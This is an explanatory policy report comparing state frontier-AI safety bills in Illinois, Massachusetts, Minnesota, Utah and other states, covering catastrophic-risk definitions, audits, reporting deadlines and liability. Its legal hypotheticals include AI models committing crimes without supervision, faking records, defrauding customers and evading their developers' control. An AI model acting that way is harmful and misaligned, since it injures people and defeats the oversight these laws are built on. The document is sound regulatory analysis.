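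Two law professors criticised the standard of fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

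Recklessness might be easier to prove than intent. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the subcommittee that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models may meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. After an attack, victims could use such a disclosure to show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer would cite the precautions in its published protocol to argue that it had not ignored the risk.

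Pensyl, whose trade group includes OpenAI, made the best case for some limit on liability, though her testimony did not mention SB 3444. She argued that product liability and strict liability suit AI badly because the outcome depends heavily on how other companies deploy a system, which its developer cannot control. That is a reason to ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, but it does not justify excusing a developer that behaved unreasonably, which SB 3444 would have done above the threshold. Pensyl also spoke well of a flexible duty of care and called for strong enforcement in any AI law.

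In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been silent on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement.

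That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text. The shield is the bill's central provision. The protocol and report are only conditions for getting it, so without the shield SB 3444 would have required almost nothing. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", and that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had named it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". OpenAI was now endorsing SB 315, a stronger bill that Anthropic also supported.

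Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The official bill history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, finally to May 22. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee that day, and the history lists no vote on it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

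## Illinois SB 315: the definition enacted in a third state

SB 315 is now Public Act 104-0538, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It made Illinois the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, and it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged. It also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither of the other states does.

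The act takes the opposite approach to SB 3444 on lawsuits, leaving existing rights and remedies intact. Cunningham, who had sponsored SB 3444, became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 on May 27, 2026, the day the House passed it.

### The definition compared with California's

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds, weapons clause, other causes and exclusions as SB 53. It also repeats SB 53's separate rule on lost share value. The two differ only in style. The Illinois act has the dollar amount in figures alone, different numbering and an "or" before the last item of each list.

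Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the definitions "virtually identical", but its summary of the Illinois text wrongly adds fraud to the crimes that count when a model commits them unsupervised. The act lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". The firm may have taken fraud from that last phrase, but theft by false pretense is narrower than fraud, because it means getting someone's property by lying to them. If an unsupervised model faked a bridge's inspection records and 60 people died when the bridge collapsed, that might be fraud in a loose sense, but the model would have stolen nothing, so the deaths would probably fall outside the definition.

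The firm's summary also shortens the weapons clause to "weapons assistance", omitting "expert-level", so it reads as though any help would count. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, describes the crimes correctly but omits "serious" before "injury".

Identical words can still have different effects, because each state defines its own crimes. In California, an assault is an attempt to injure someone, so almost any violent attack includes one. In Illinois, assault means making someone fear a blow. The blow itself is battery, a separate crime that the definition does not list. On a strict reading, a robot that seriously injured 60 people by striking them from behind would have committed assault under California law but not under Illinois law. A court would probably avoid that result by giving "assault" its everyday meaning. Still, the drafters seem to have copied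 California's list without checking it against the Illinois criminal code. The list includes "theft by false pretense," for example, which the Illinois code treats as theft by deception.

SB 315 omits SB 53's second copy of the definition, which extends whistleblower protection to people who report dangers from smaller models. The resulting gap in protection is probably small, since Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who tell the authorities about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, whatever the size of the model.

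The other change could matter more in the long run. From 2029, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers SB 315, must report every year with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". It could recommend a lower casualty threshold or a longer list of causes, though only the legislature could adopt either. California also reviews its definitions every year, but that review does not cover "catastrophic risk".

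### How the wording reached Illinois

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Grayslake, sponsored SB 315. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* also shows her as the sponsor of two earlier bills with the same definition, SB 3261 and SB 3312.

SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, borrows its definition from California's SB 53 and repeats 13 of that law's 16 opening findings almost word for word. The three it drops are the claim that California leads the world in AI and two references to the state's expert working group and its report. "Californians" became "Illinoisans", and "wildfire forecasting and prevention" became "agriculture". SB 3261 keeps the full sentence naming specific dangers, which New York's drafters had shortened.

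SB 3261 would have given California's definition more force than SB 53 does, by making it part of the test for whether a company could release a model. A large developer could not "use or deploy" a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and its safety plan had to be good enough to prevent such a risk. The bill also required a yearly outside audit. It added a "child safety risk" with no casualty threshold, which covered chatbots whose behavior toward even one minor could lead to death, injury or severe emotional distress.

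SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), was much closer to a plain copy of SB 53. Edly-Allen filed it on February 3, 2026. It replaced CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, with "ILCompute", but provided that an acceptable federal standard need not require incident reports "to the State of California". SB 315 corrected this to Illinois.

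| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 3312 | Illinois SB 3261 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | Original | Same | Same | Same |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
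| Highest penalty per violation for a large developer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 315 took its title and most of its text from SB 3312. The wording of the definition supports this, since both bills use California's phrase "doing any of the following", while SB 3261 has "doing the following". SB 315 also contains an audit provision, which SB 3312 lacks. SB 3261 has one in different words, and Didech's HB 3506 had proposed one a year earlier. SB 315's reporting deadline and penalties match New York's.

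### Passage, signature and starting dates

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, dates the filing to January 24, 2025, two weeks before HB 3506. Don Harmon, the Senate president, filed the bill under the title "Business-Tech", which suggests it was one of the placeholders that Illinois legislators file early and fill in later. The bill stalled in April 2025. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its whole text with the AI safety act.

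On May 21, the Senate adopted her amendment and three others and passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it unamended on May 27, 110 to 0. Didech, the House sponsor, filed a motion that day to reconsider the vote and withdrew it on May 29, which is probably why LegiScan gives that date for passage by both houses. SB 3312, no longer needed, went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026).

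Pritzker signed SB 315 on Monday, July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Wilson Sonsini, 2026). CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* also reports a Monday signing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, apparently by mistake. The headline of Davis Wright Tremaine's alert says Illinois "enacts" the law, but the text describes the governor's decision as pending.

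The same alert could mislead readers about when the duties begin. It lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports under the date January 1, 2028, but in the act that date applies only to the framework and the audit. Transparency reports and incident reporting start when the act takes effect, on January 1, 2027.

As a result, a large developer that releases a new model in 2027 must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have one. In practice, California's law already requires large developers to have a framework.

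### Three days to apply the definition

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer has learned enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule as California and New York for imminent threats of death or serious injury.

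The short deadline makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose a poisoning seriously injures 60 people, and the police tell a developer that the attacker used its model. The developer must report the incident if the harm came from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. To decide, it has to judge whether the model's help was expert-level and whether the same information was available elsewhere. Illinois gives it three days to read chat logs and search the chemical literature, compared with two weeks in California. A cautious company would probably report first and correct the report later, which the act allows.

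SB 315 also leaves unclear whether the harm itself must cross the threshold. If someone uses expert-level help to make a weapon that could have killed hundreds, but it injures only 12 people, a catastrophic risk has arguably materialized even though no catastrophe followed. SB 3261 settled the point by counting only harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 315 went back to California's looser phrase, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

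A developer covered by all three states' laws can now assess a model against a single definition of catastrophe, but it must report to California on one schedule and to New York and Illinois on another. Davis Wright Tremaine describes these laws as a de facto national standard, which fits the shared definition, but the duties that depend on that definition fit Levi and colleagues' description of an emerging patchwork.

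### What an auditor has to decide

Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* calls the act the first of its kind in the country, which is true of the audit but of little else in the act.

Each year, a large frontier developer must pay a third party to check whether it has complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must see all reasonably necessary material without redactions. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish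 a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has violated the act before.

In California, the company is usually the only one that applies the definition to its own models. The attorney general can disagree, but mostly has to rely on what the company has published unless an employee comes forward. The Illinois act adds an outside auditor who has seen the test results. To judge compliance, the auditor must also apply the definition, because the framework must describe how the company identifies models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The audit also covers the ban on materially misleading statements about such risks, but the auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe.

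If a company's framework covers only models that could help someone kill thousands of people, and its staff follow it perfectly, an auditor who checks only for compliance with the framework would find nothing wrong. Comparing the framework with the act would show that the company has no process for smaller attacks that still meet the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which looks like a material deviation. The same gap could exist in California, where no one has a duty to look for it.

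Auditors will find the vaguer parts of the definition harder to apply. Suppose tests show that a model can find the mistake in a failed nerve-agent synthesis, but the company leaves this out of its published assessment because every step appears somewhere in old journals. The auditor would have to decide whether scattered papers are "substantially similar" to an answer tailored to one person's failed experiment, and whether the help was "expert-level", a term that none of the three laws defines. Published audit reports could be among the first independent interpretations of these terms. They would not bind a court, but officials in California and New York, whose laws use the same terms, could also read them.

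How much the public learns will depend on how specific the companies and their auditors are. A company could write its framework so loosely that no auditor could show the company had departed from it. SB 3261 would have required auditors to report any passage in the safety plan that was too unclear to check, but SB 315 does not.

The audit provisions also changed in the ten days before the Senate vote, while the definition stayed the same. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version Edly-Allen filed on May 11, required audits from 2027 and a list of "any identified instances of noncompliance". The final text delays the audits by a year and requires a list of only "material deviations". The May 11 version let the attorney general see the auditor's report with only the redactions required by federal law, but the enacted version also lets companies redact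 trade secrets and security details. The final text is stricter in other respects, since it adds rules on auditors' competence and financial interests.

The delay to 2028 is practical because few people can do these audits yet. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that a "nascent industry" of AI auditors needed time to grow, and the final law omitted the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's timetable leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no settled standard exists for deciding whether a chatbot's chemistry advice is as good as a specialist's.

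The definition's omissions will also limit audits. An auditor can truthfully report that a company has substantially complied even if its framework omits a finding that its model is excellent at helping criminals with cyberattacks they direct themselves.

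## Massachusetts S. 2630 and Minnesota HF 4532

Massachusetts Senate Bill 2630 (S. 2630) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word. Minnesota House File 4532 (HF 4532) takes its structure and most of its phrases from New York's original definition of critical harm. Its thresholds are much lower, at 25 people or $1 million instead of 100 people or $1 billion.

Neither bill has become law. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a reworked version of S. 2630 as part of a larger bill. HF 4532 never got past its first committee.

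### Massachusetts copies California

Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, filed S. 37, the predecessor of S. 2630, in January 2025. His summary, on the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, included a kill switch for the highest-risk models, an idea that CSIS traces to California's SB 1047. The legislature's technology committee then replaced the text with S. 2630, which has no kill switch. The new draft was filed on October 8, 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53.

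The Massachusetts Legislature's text of S. 2630 repeats the definition in full, including its exclusions and the second copy in the whistleblower protections.

The Massachusetts drafters mostly changed names. Developers would report to the attorney general instead of California's emergency services office, and a planned computing cluster became "MassCompute". Some of the California wording fits awkwardly. Employees may use "the hotline described in this section", but the section doesn't describe one. The list of crimes includes theft, which Massachusetts law calls larceny.

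S. 2630 has the same main duties, reporting deadlines and maximum penalty as SB 53, so a company that already complies with SB 53 would have little more to do beyond reporting to a new office.

### The Massachusetts Senate's rewrite

The last action listed in the Massachusetts Legislature's history of S. 2630 is its referral to the Senate Ways and Means Committee on October 16, 2025. In July 2026, Representative Cusack of Braintree proposed adding S. 2630's AI chapter to a large economic development bill that the House was considering. The proposal, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, kept both copies of the definition unchanged but added yearly audits and regular outside evaluations of the models themselves.

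CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade groups, opposed the amendment because of the audits but did not object to the definition. They argued that no recognized standards or licenses exist for AI auditors, and that Massachusetts should study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. They also warned about the burden on small businesses and startups, though the amendment would require audits only of developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The House passed its bill on July 8. The legislature's page for Cusack's amendment does not show its outcome.

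The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* contains the Senate's own version of the chapter. This version changes "more than 50 people" to "not less than 50" and makes the same change to the $1 billion figure. An incident with exactly 50 victims would therefore count in Massachusetts but not in California. The drafters were probably following the state's usual style, but the same habit seems to have caused a mistake elsewhere in the chapter. S. 2630 gave developers 30 days to publish a changed framework. The Senate version requires them to publish it "not less than 30 days after" the change, which literally means waiting at least 30 days.

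Another wording change makes the causes slightly less clear. California's definition covers an incident involving a model "doing" one of the listed things, while the Senate's covers an incident involving a model "that" does one of them. Read literally, the Senate's wording could refer to what the model does in general rather than what it did in the incident. If a model known to give expert help with weapons caused harm through bad medical advice, it might then meet the weapons clause. A court would probably reject that reading.

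The Senate also made deliberate changes outside the definition. Its version would make theft of a model's weights a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, and would raise penalties for repeat violations to $3 million. Like Illinois's SB 315, it drops the second copy of the definition.

The Senate also adopted amendment 471, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a Senate press release on a senator's website. The text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), does not change the definition but would make outsiders apply it more directly than Illinois does. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law. Massachusetts would also require an outside evaluation at least every 120 days, in which evaluators with access to the company's most capable models assess "each type of catastrophic risk" for themselves. They would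 have to publish a report stating whether they disagree with the company's own assessment.

The trade groups' concern about standards applies to this amendment too. The attorney general would have a year to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators, and the first audits and evaluations could be due before that year ends. The plan would also have to explore licensing evaluators to look at harms that "do not meet the definition of catastrophic risk", so the senators evidently knew that the definition leaves some harms out.

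The Senate passed the bill just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026), and sent it back to the House. Passage of the AI chapter now depends on the two chambers agreeing on the bill's many other provisions. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026) counts 365 policy sections in the bill, and the Gazette describes one of them, on tax rebates, as controversial.

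Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* in November that 13 bills were still in negotiation and that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish them all. The economic development bill is probably one of the 13. Any bill that does not reach Governor Maura Healey by January 5, 2027 will expire.

### Minnesota lowers New York's thresholds

Representative Katie Jones introduced HF 4532 on March 23, 2026, according to LegiList's *HF 4532* (2026). The bill copied New York's original RAISE definition, which the New York Assembly had voted to replace on March 11. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4532* (2026) also kept the New York act's name, the "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act".

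The table shows how closely each bill follows its source.

| | Massachusetts S. 2630, compared with California's law | Minnesota HF 4532, compared with New York's original text |
|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Catastrophic risk (verbatim) | Critical harm (verbatim) |
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 dead or seriously injured (verbatim) | 25 or more, and mental injury counts (new) |
| Damage threshold | More than $1 billion (verbatim) | At least $1 million (new) |
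| Single-incident rule | Yes (verbatim) | None, as in New York |
| Causal link | "Materially contribute" (verbatim) | "Caused or materially enabled" (verbatim), without New York's test for harm by another person |
| Weapons clause | Expert-level assistance in creation or release (verbatim) | Creation or use, with no level of help stated (verbatim) |
| Other causes | Autonomous cyberattack or listed crimes; evading control (verbatim) | Autonomous crime (reworded) |
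| Exclusions | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software, lost share value (verbatim) | No comparable list, as in New York |
| Models covered | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations (verbatim) | Any AI model (new) |

The $1 million figure could be a mistake for $1 billion, but the drafters also cut the casualty threshold to a quarter of New York's, so they probably meant to lower both. CSIS found that all current US bills used thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, but it did not look at Minnesota, and HF 4532 is an exception.

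The lower casualty threshold is easier to defend than the lower damage threshold. A nerve-agent attack that killed 30 people would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but would fall below both California's threshold and New York's original one. Losses of $1 million are much more common than such attacks. Minnesota's bill also has no single-incident rule, so many small losses might together reach the damage threshold. For example, an AI agent that handled invoices unsupervised could cause a critical harm by defrauding 1,000 customers of $1,000 each.

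Mental injury might add up in the same way. If an unsupervised model sent violent threats to 25 people over a year and left each of them with an anxiety disorder, that could count. A chatbot that merely made its users lonelier would not meet the definition, because the harm must come from a CBRN weapon or from conduct that would be a crime.

Minnesota's HF 4532 applies to anyone who has trained at least one "artificial intelligence model", a term broad enough to include simple statistical software. New York's original law applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. HF 4532 has no exception for small developers or harmless models, so a student who trained a program to recognize birdsong would have to publish a safety protocol before "deploying" it, a term the bill does not define. The protocol would have to explain, among other things, how to test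 whether the program could contribute to a chemical attack.

Minnesota may also have widened the clause on autonomous crime by rewording it. New York's clause required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, even when its offense was aiding someone else's crime. Minnesota's drafters compressed the clause into one sentence ending with "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of a crime". A lawyer could argue that the requirement does not apply to those final words, so the bill covers a model that helps a gang carry out a ransomware attack. That would fill the largest gap in the California wording, but the more natural reading keeps New York's requirement.

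Minnesota's definition, like New York's, does not include loss of control as a cause. In the bill, loss of control appears only among the things a developer's tests must consider.

HF 4532 went to the House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee, and track.mn's *HF4532* lists no hearing. The bill's Senate companion gained a second sponsor in April but made no further progress, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026). Minnesota's regular session ended in May, so supporters would almost certainly have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

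### Disclosing a risk or being barred from taking it

The biggest practical difference between the two bills is what a developer must do after it finds a risk. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can give expert-level help with nerve agents, and that users get around its safeguards about one time in twenty.

Under S. 2630, a large developer would have to assess that risk as its framework describes, publish a summary of the results and avoid misleading statements about them. It could then release the model unless its own framework prohibited the release. Amendment 471 would add a published opinion from an outside evaluator, but even a strongly negative opinion would not block the release.

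HF 4532 keeps the ban that New York later dropped, under which a developer "must not deploy" a model if doing so creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Minnesota's attorney general could ask a court to stop the release and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same maximums as New York's June 2025 text. The bill does not define "unreasonable", so a court would have to decide whether, for example, a failure rate of one in twenty was too high, given how much harm the model could do and what better safeguards would cost.

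HF 4532 copies New York's ban but leaves out the "probable consequence" test, which would have made that ban hard to enforce in a case like this. Minnesota would need to show only that the release created an unreasonable risk of an attack that the model "materially enabled", so its ban is much stronger than New York's.

It also covers much smaller harms. The maker of the invoice agent would break the law by releasing it with an unreasonable risk of $1 million in fraud, even if the agent could not injure anyone. A legislature could reasonably want a rule against that, but the rule would have little to do with catastrophes.

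### Minnesota's private right of action

In Massachusetts, only the attorney general could sue for the penalties in S. 2630. Under Minnesota's HF 4532, a person "injured by a violation" could sue for damages and attorney fees, a right that neither S. 2630 nor New York's act included.

The victim would sue over the violation, so the injuries would not have to reach the threshold for critical harm. If a company released the nerve-agent model despite an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and an attacker used it to poison three people, the three could sue. No critical harm would have occurred, but the release would still have been illegal. They would have to prove that the illegal release caused their injuries, and the company would probably blame the attacker. A company's failure to publish its protocol would be much harder to link to anyone's injury.

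Under HF 4532, unlike Illinois's SB 3444, the number of people actually hurt would not decide whether victims could sue.

The clause creating the private right of action has a drafting error, however. It allows suits over a violation of "this section", meaning section 325M.42, which covers only enforcement and imposes no duties on developers. The duties are in section 325M.41, which the neighboring clause on the attorney general cites correctly. Read literally, the private right of action would allow no suits. Minnesota courts presume that the legislature intends every part of a statute to have effect, so a judge would probably read the clause as referring to the duties, but a developer sued under it would have an obvious argument for dismissal.

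## Utah HB 286 and bills in other Republican-led states

In 2026, legislators in four Republican-led states (Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Louisiana) proposed bills built on the California wording, but none became law. Michigan's Republican-sponsored bill had used a related draft in 2025. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills would also have required companies to plan for the harm that chatbots can do to children. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) also found this combination in Edly-Allen's SB 3261 in Illinois.

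### Utah's definition

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked for Google, unveiled HB 286 the day before Utah's legislative session opened in January. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026), credits AI experts and child safety groups with "extensive input". Deseret News' *Deadly AI relationships with children* (2026) reports that some of the state's AI policy experts were already worried the bill would put Utah at odds with the Trump administration.

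The substitute text that Fiefia proposed in late January, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), splits California's definition into two terms. "Catastrophic loss" covers the casualties or damage, and "catastrophic risk" covers the risk of contributing to them. The thresholds, listed causes and exclusions follow California's and appear in the same order.

Utah's weapons clause requires only "assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, while California's requires "expert-level assistance". Suppose a poisoner poses as a university lab, and a model writes the emails that persuade a chemical supplier to sell to him. Those emails probably fall short of California's standard, because any competent office worker could have written them. They could meet Utah's if they contributed materially to an attack that might kill or injure more than 50 people. The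 exclusion for public information would not help the developer, because nobody else had published the emails. Trivial help, such as explaining a term from a chemistry textbook, would still not count, because the information is public and would not contribute materially to an attack.

Utah's version omitted "expert-level," so developers would also have avoided disputes over what the term means. The drafters rewrote most of the sentence in a plainer style, so they may have cut the term without intending to broaden what the clause covers.

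Their other edits had smaller effects. Utah's "serious bodily injury" excludes purely psychological harm, which California's "serious injury" could include. Illinois kept California's "theft by false pretense", but Utah's bill has "theft by deception, under Utah law", which suggests that someone checked the list of crimes against the state's own code. One edit introduced a drafting error. In California's text the model does the listed things, but in Utah's the developer's activity contributes to a loss "by" doing them. Read literally, the last item is the developer's activity evading the developer's control, though a court would surely take it to mean the model.

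### How the bill joined catastrophe to child safety

In the House debate, Fiefia cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI. A definition with a threshold of 50 casualties could not cover that case, so HB 286 also defines "child safety risk", which, like the similar term in Illinois's SB 3261, has no casualty threshold. The term applies only if the chatbot's behavior would count as intentional or reckless in a human, and the chatbot has at least a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors.

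The bill uses a third term, "covered risk", to mean either kind of risk, but it mostly treats the two separately. A large developer would write a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks and, if it ran a qualifying chatbot, a separate "child protection plan". It would publish separate summaries of its assessments under each plan. Both plans would have the same regulator (Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy), the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and the same penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

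The bill also forbids misleading omissions about covered risks, while California's law mentions only statements. A company that published a reassuring summary but left out a test in which its model gave expert-level help with nerve agents would therefore more clearly violate the Utah bill than the California law.

The bill's whistleblower protections differ most from California's because they do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would have protected an employee who reported a "specific and substantial threat to public health or safety", or to the health or safety of a minor. An engineer who found that a model was very good at helping criminals run cyberattacks could have reported it with protection, even though the company's public safety plan would not have had to mention that risk.

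Under HB 286, harm from a catastrophic risk would be a reportable incident only if it actually reached more than 50 people or $1 billion, a question Illinois's SB 315 leaves open. Theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

### The White House memo

A House committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0 on January 27, according to *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) by the bill tracker PRIA. On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for postponing a bill without a vote, on a motion by Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican.

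A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and does not mention the definition, CBRN weapons or any other part of the bill.

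Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had earlier held several conversations with Fiefia over about two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. According to Axios' unnamed source, they offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable to them.

Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, came closest to explaining the White House's opposition. He said it had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). If the concern was that safety reports would expose sensitive details about weapons, the bill already addressed much of it by letting developers redact anything that national security required and by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted the explanation, pointing out that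 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had also pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Axios's account fits better with White House opposition to any state regulation of frontier developers than with an objection only to the catastrophe half of HB 286. The two halves were easy to separate, so officials who objected to only one could have asked Fiefia to delete it. Sacks had also criticised California's law, which HB 286 plainly resembled, for adding to a patchwork of state rules. The narrower objection is still possible, since the December 2025 executive order behind the White House's position exempts child safety from preemption. Consistent with that, an official told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment on the memo itself.

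Fiefia told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue", not as an order to stop. By late March he was blunter, telling NPR that Congress was gridlocked and "can't act". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that regulation should be left to the states. He was talking mainly about sexualized chatbots for children, which he contrasted with models developed to compete with China, so his remarks supported the half of the bill on protecting children more than the other half.

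The House never voted on HB 286. It struck the bill's enacting clause on March 6, which is how Utah disposes of bills left over at the end of a session. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the "mid-session attack memo" for the bill's failure. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the memo came a few days before the House set the bill aside.

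The House circled the bill a week before the memo, not after it. White House pressure may still explain the delay, since the private conversations had probably begun by the time the House circled the bill. The memo then made it much harder for the House to take the bill up again. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation.

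### What the other states copied

The addition of child-safety provisions does not explain the changes to the weapons clause. Nebraska's and Tennessee's bills and Illinois's SB 3261 all have such provisions and keep "expert-level assistance". Utah's bill dropped the qualifier, but its child-safety provisions did not require that. Louisiana's bill, which does not deal with children, rewrote the clause the most.

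| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898, before House amendments | Louisiana SB 474 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Any assistance | Expert-level | Expert-level | Expert-level |
| Weapons covered | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN | Chemical and biological only |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | California's four | California's four | California's four | Any felony |
| Who must plan for child safety | Large frontier developers that run chatbots | Any large chatbot provider | Any large chatbot provider | Nobody |

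Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083*, which Senators Storer and Bosn introduced on January 15, 2026, repeats the California definition almost word for word. The only substantive change is again "theft by deception". The bill would require a single "public safety and child protection plan", but each company would complete only the parts that apply to it. A company with a popular chatbot and $25 million in revenue would have to address child safety even if it rented its model from someone else, a case Utah's bill did not cover.

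Nebraska's attorney general could also have changed the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer by regulation, whereas California's agency can only recommend changes. Neither power covers the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The child-safety half of Nebraska's LB 1083 helped it attract a range of supporters. According to the Nebraska Legislature's committee record, those at the hearing included the Nebraska Catholic Conference, the Nebraska Family Alliance, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the attorney general's office and Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project. The record lists no opponents. The legislature still postponed the bill indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). A separate chatbot safety act became law the same day as part of LB 525, with 49 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act*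 (2026).

In Tennessee, Representative Jason Zachary's House Bill 1898 has the same title as Illinois's SB 3261, so the two probably came from a shared template. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) summarises the bill's definition, which lists the same causes as California's, including the weapons clause. The summary gives the threshold as "50 people" instead of more than 50, but this is probably shorthand, since it uses "more than 50" for incidents.

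A second difference is that the summary excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a similar form" but omits California's condition, which rules out citing a rival's chatbot as the source. This difference would matter more if it were in the bill itself.

The child-safety provisions are not quite consistent either. As LegiList describes them, any large chatbot provider would have to write a child safety plan, but a "child safety risk" could arise only from a chatbot that a frontier developer runs on its own model. A company running a chatbot on someone else's model would therefore have to plan for a risk that its chatbot could not pose under the bill's definition.

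Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wrote letters opposing the bill. NetChoice's letter came from its vice president (Bos (2026), in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*). CCIA (2026) criticises the definition, arguing that the bill relies on "outdated and overly broad" ideas of catastrophic risk that California and New York had since abandoned, and that it lacks clear thresholds. But the definition LegiList summarises has the numerical thresholds that California enacted and New York had just adopted.

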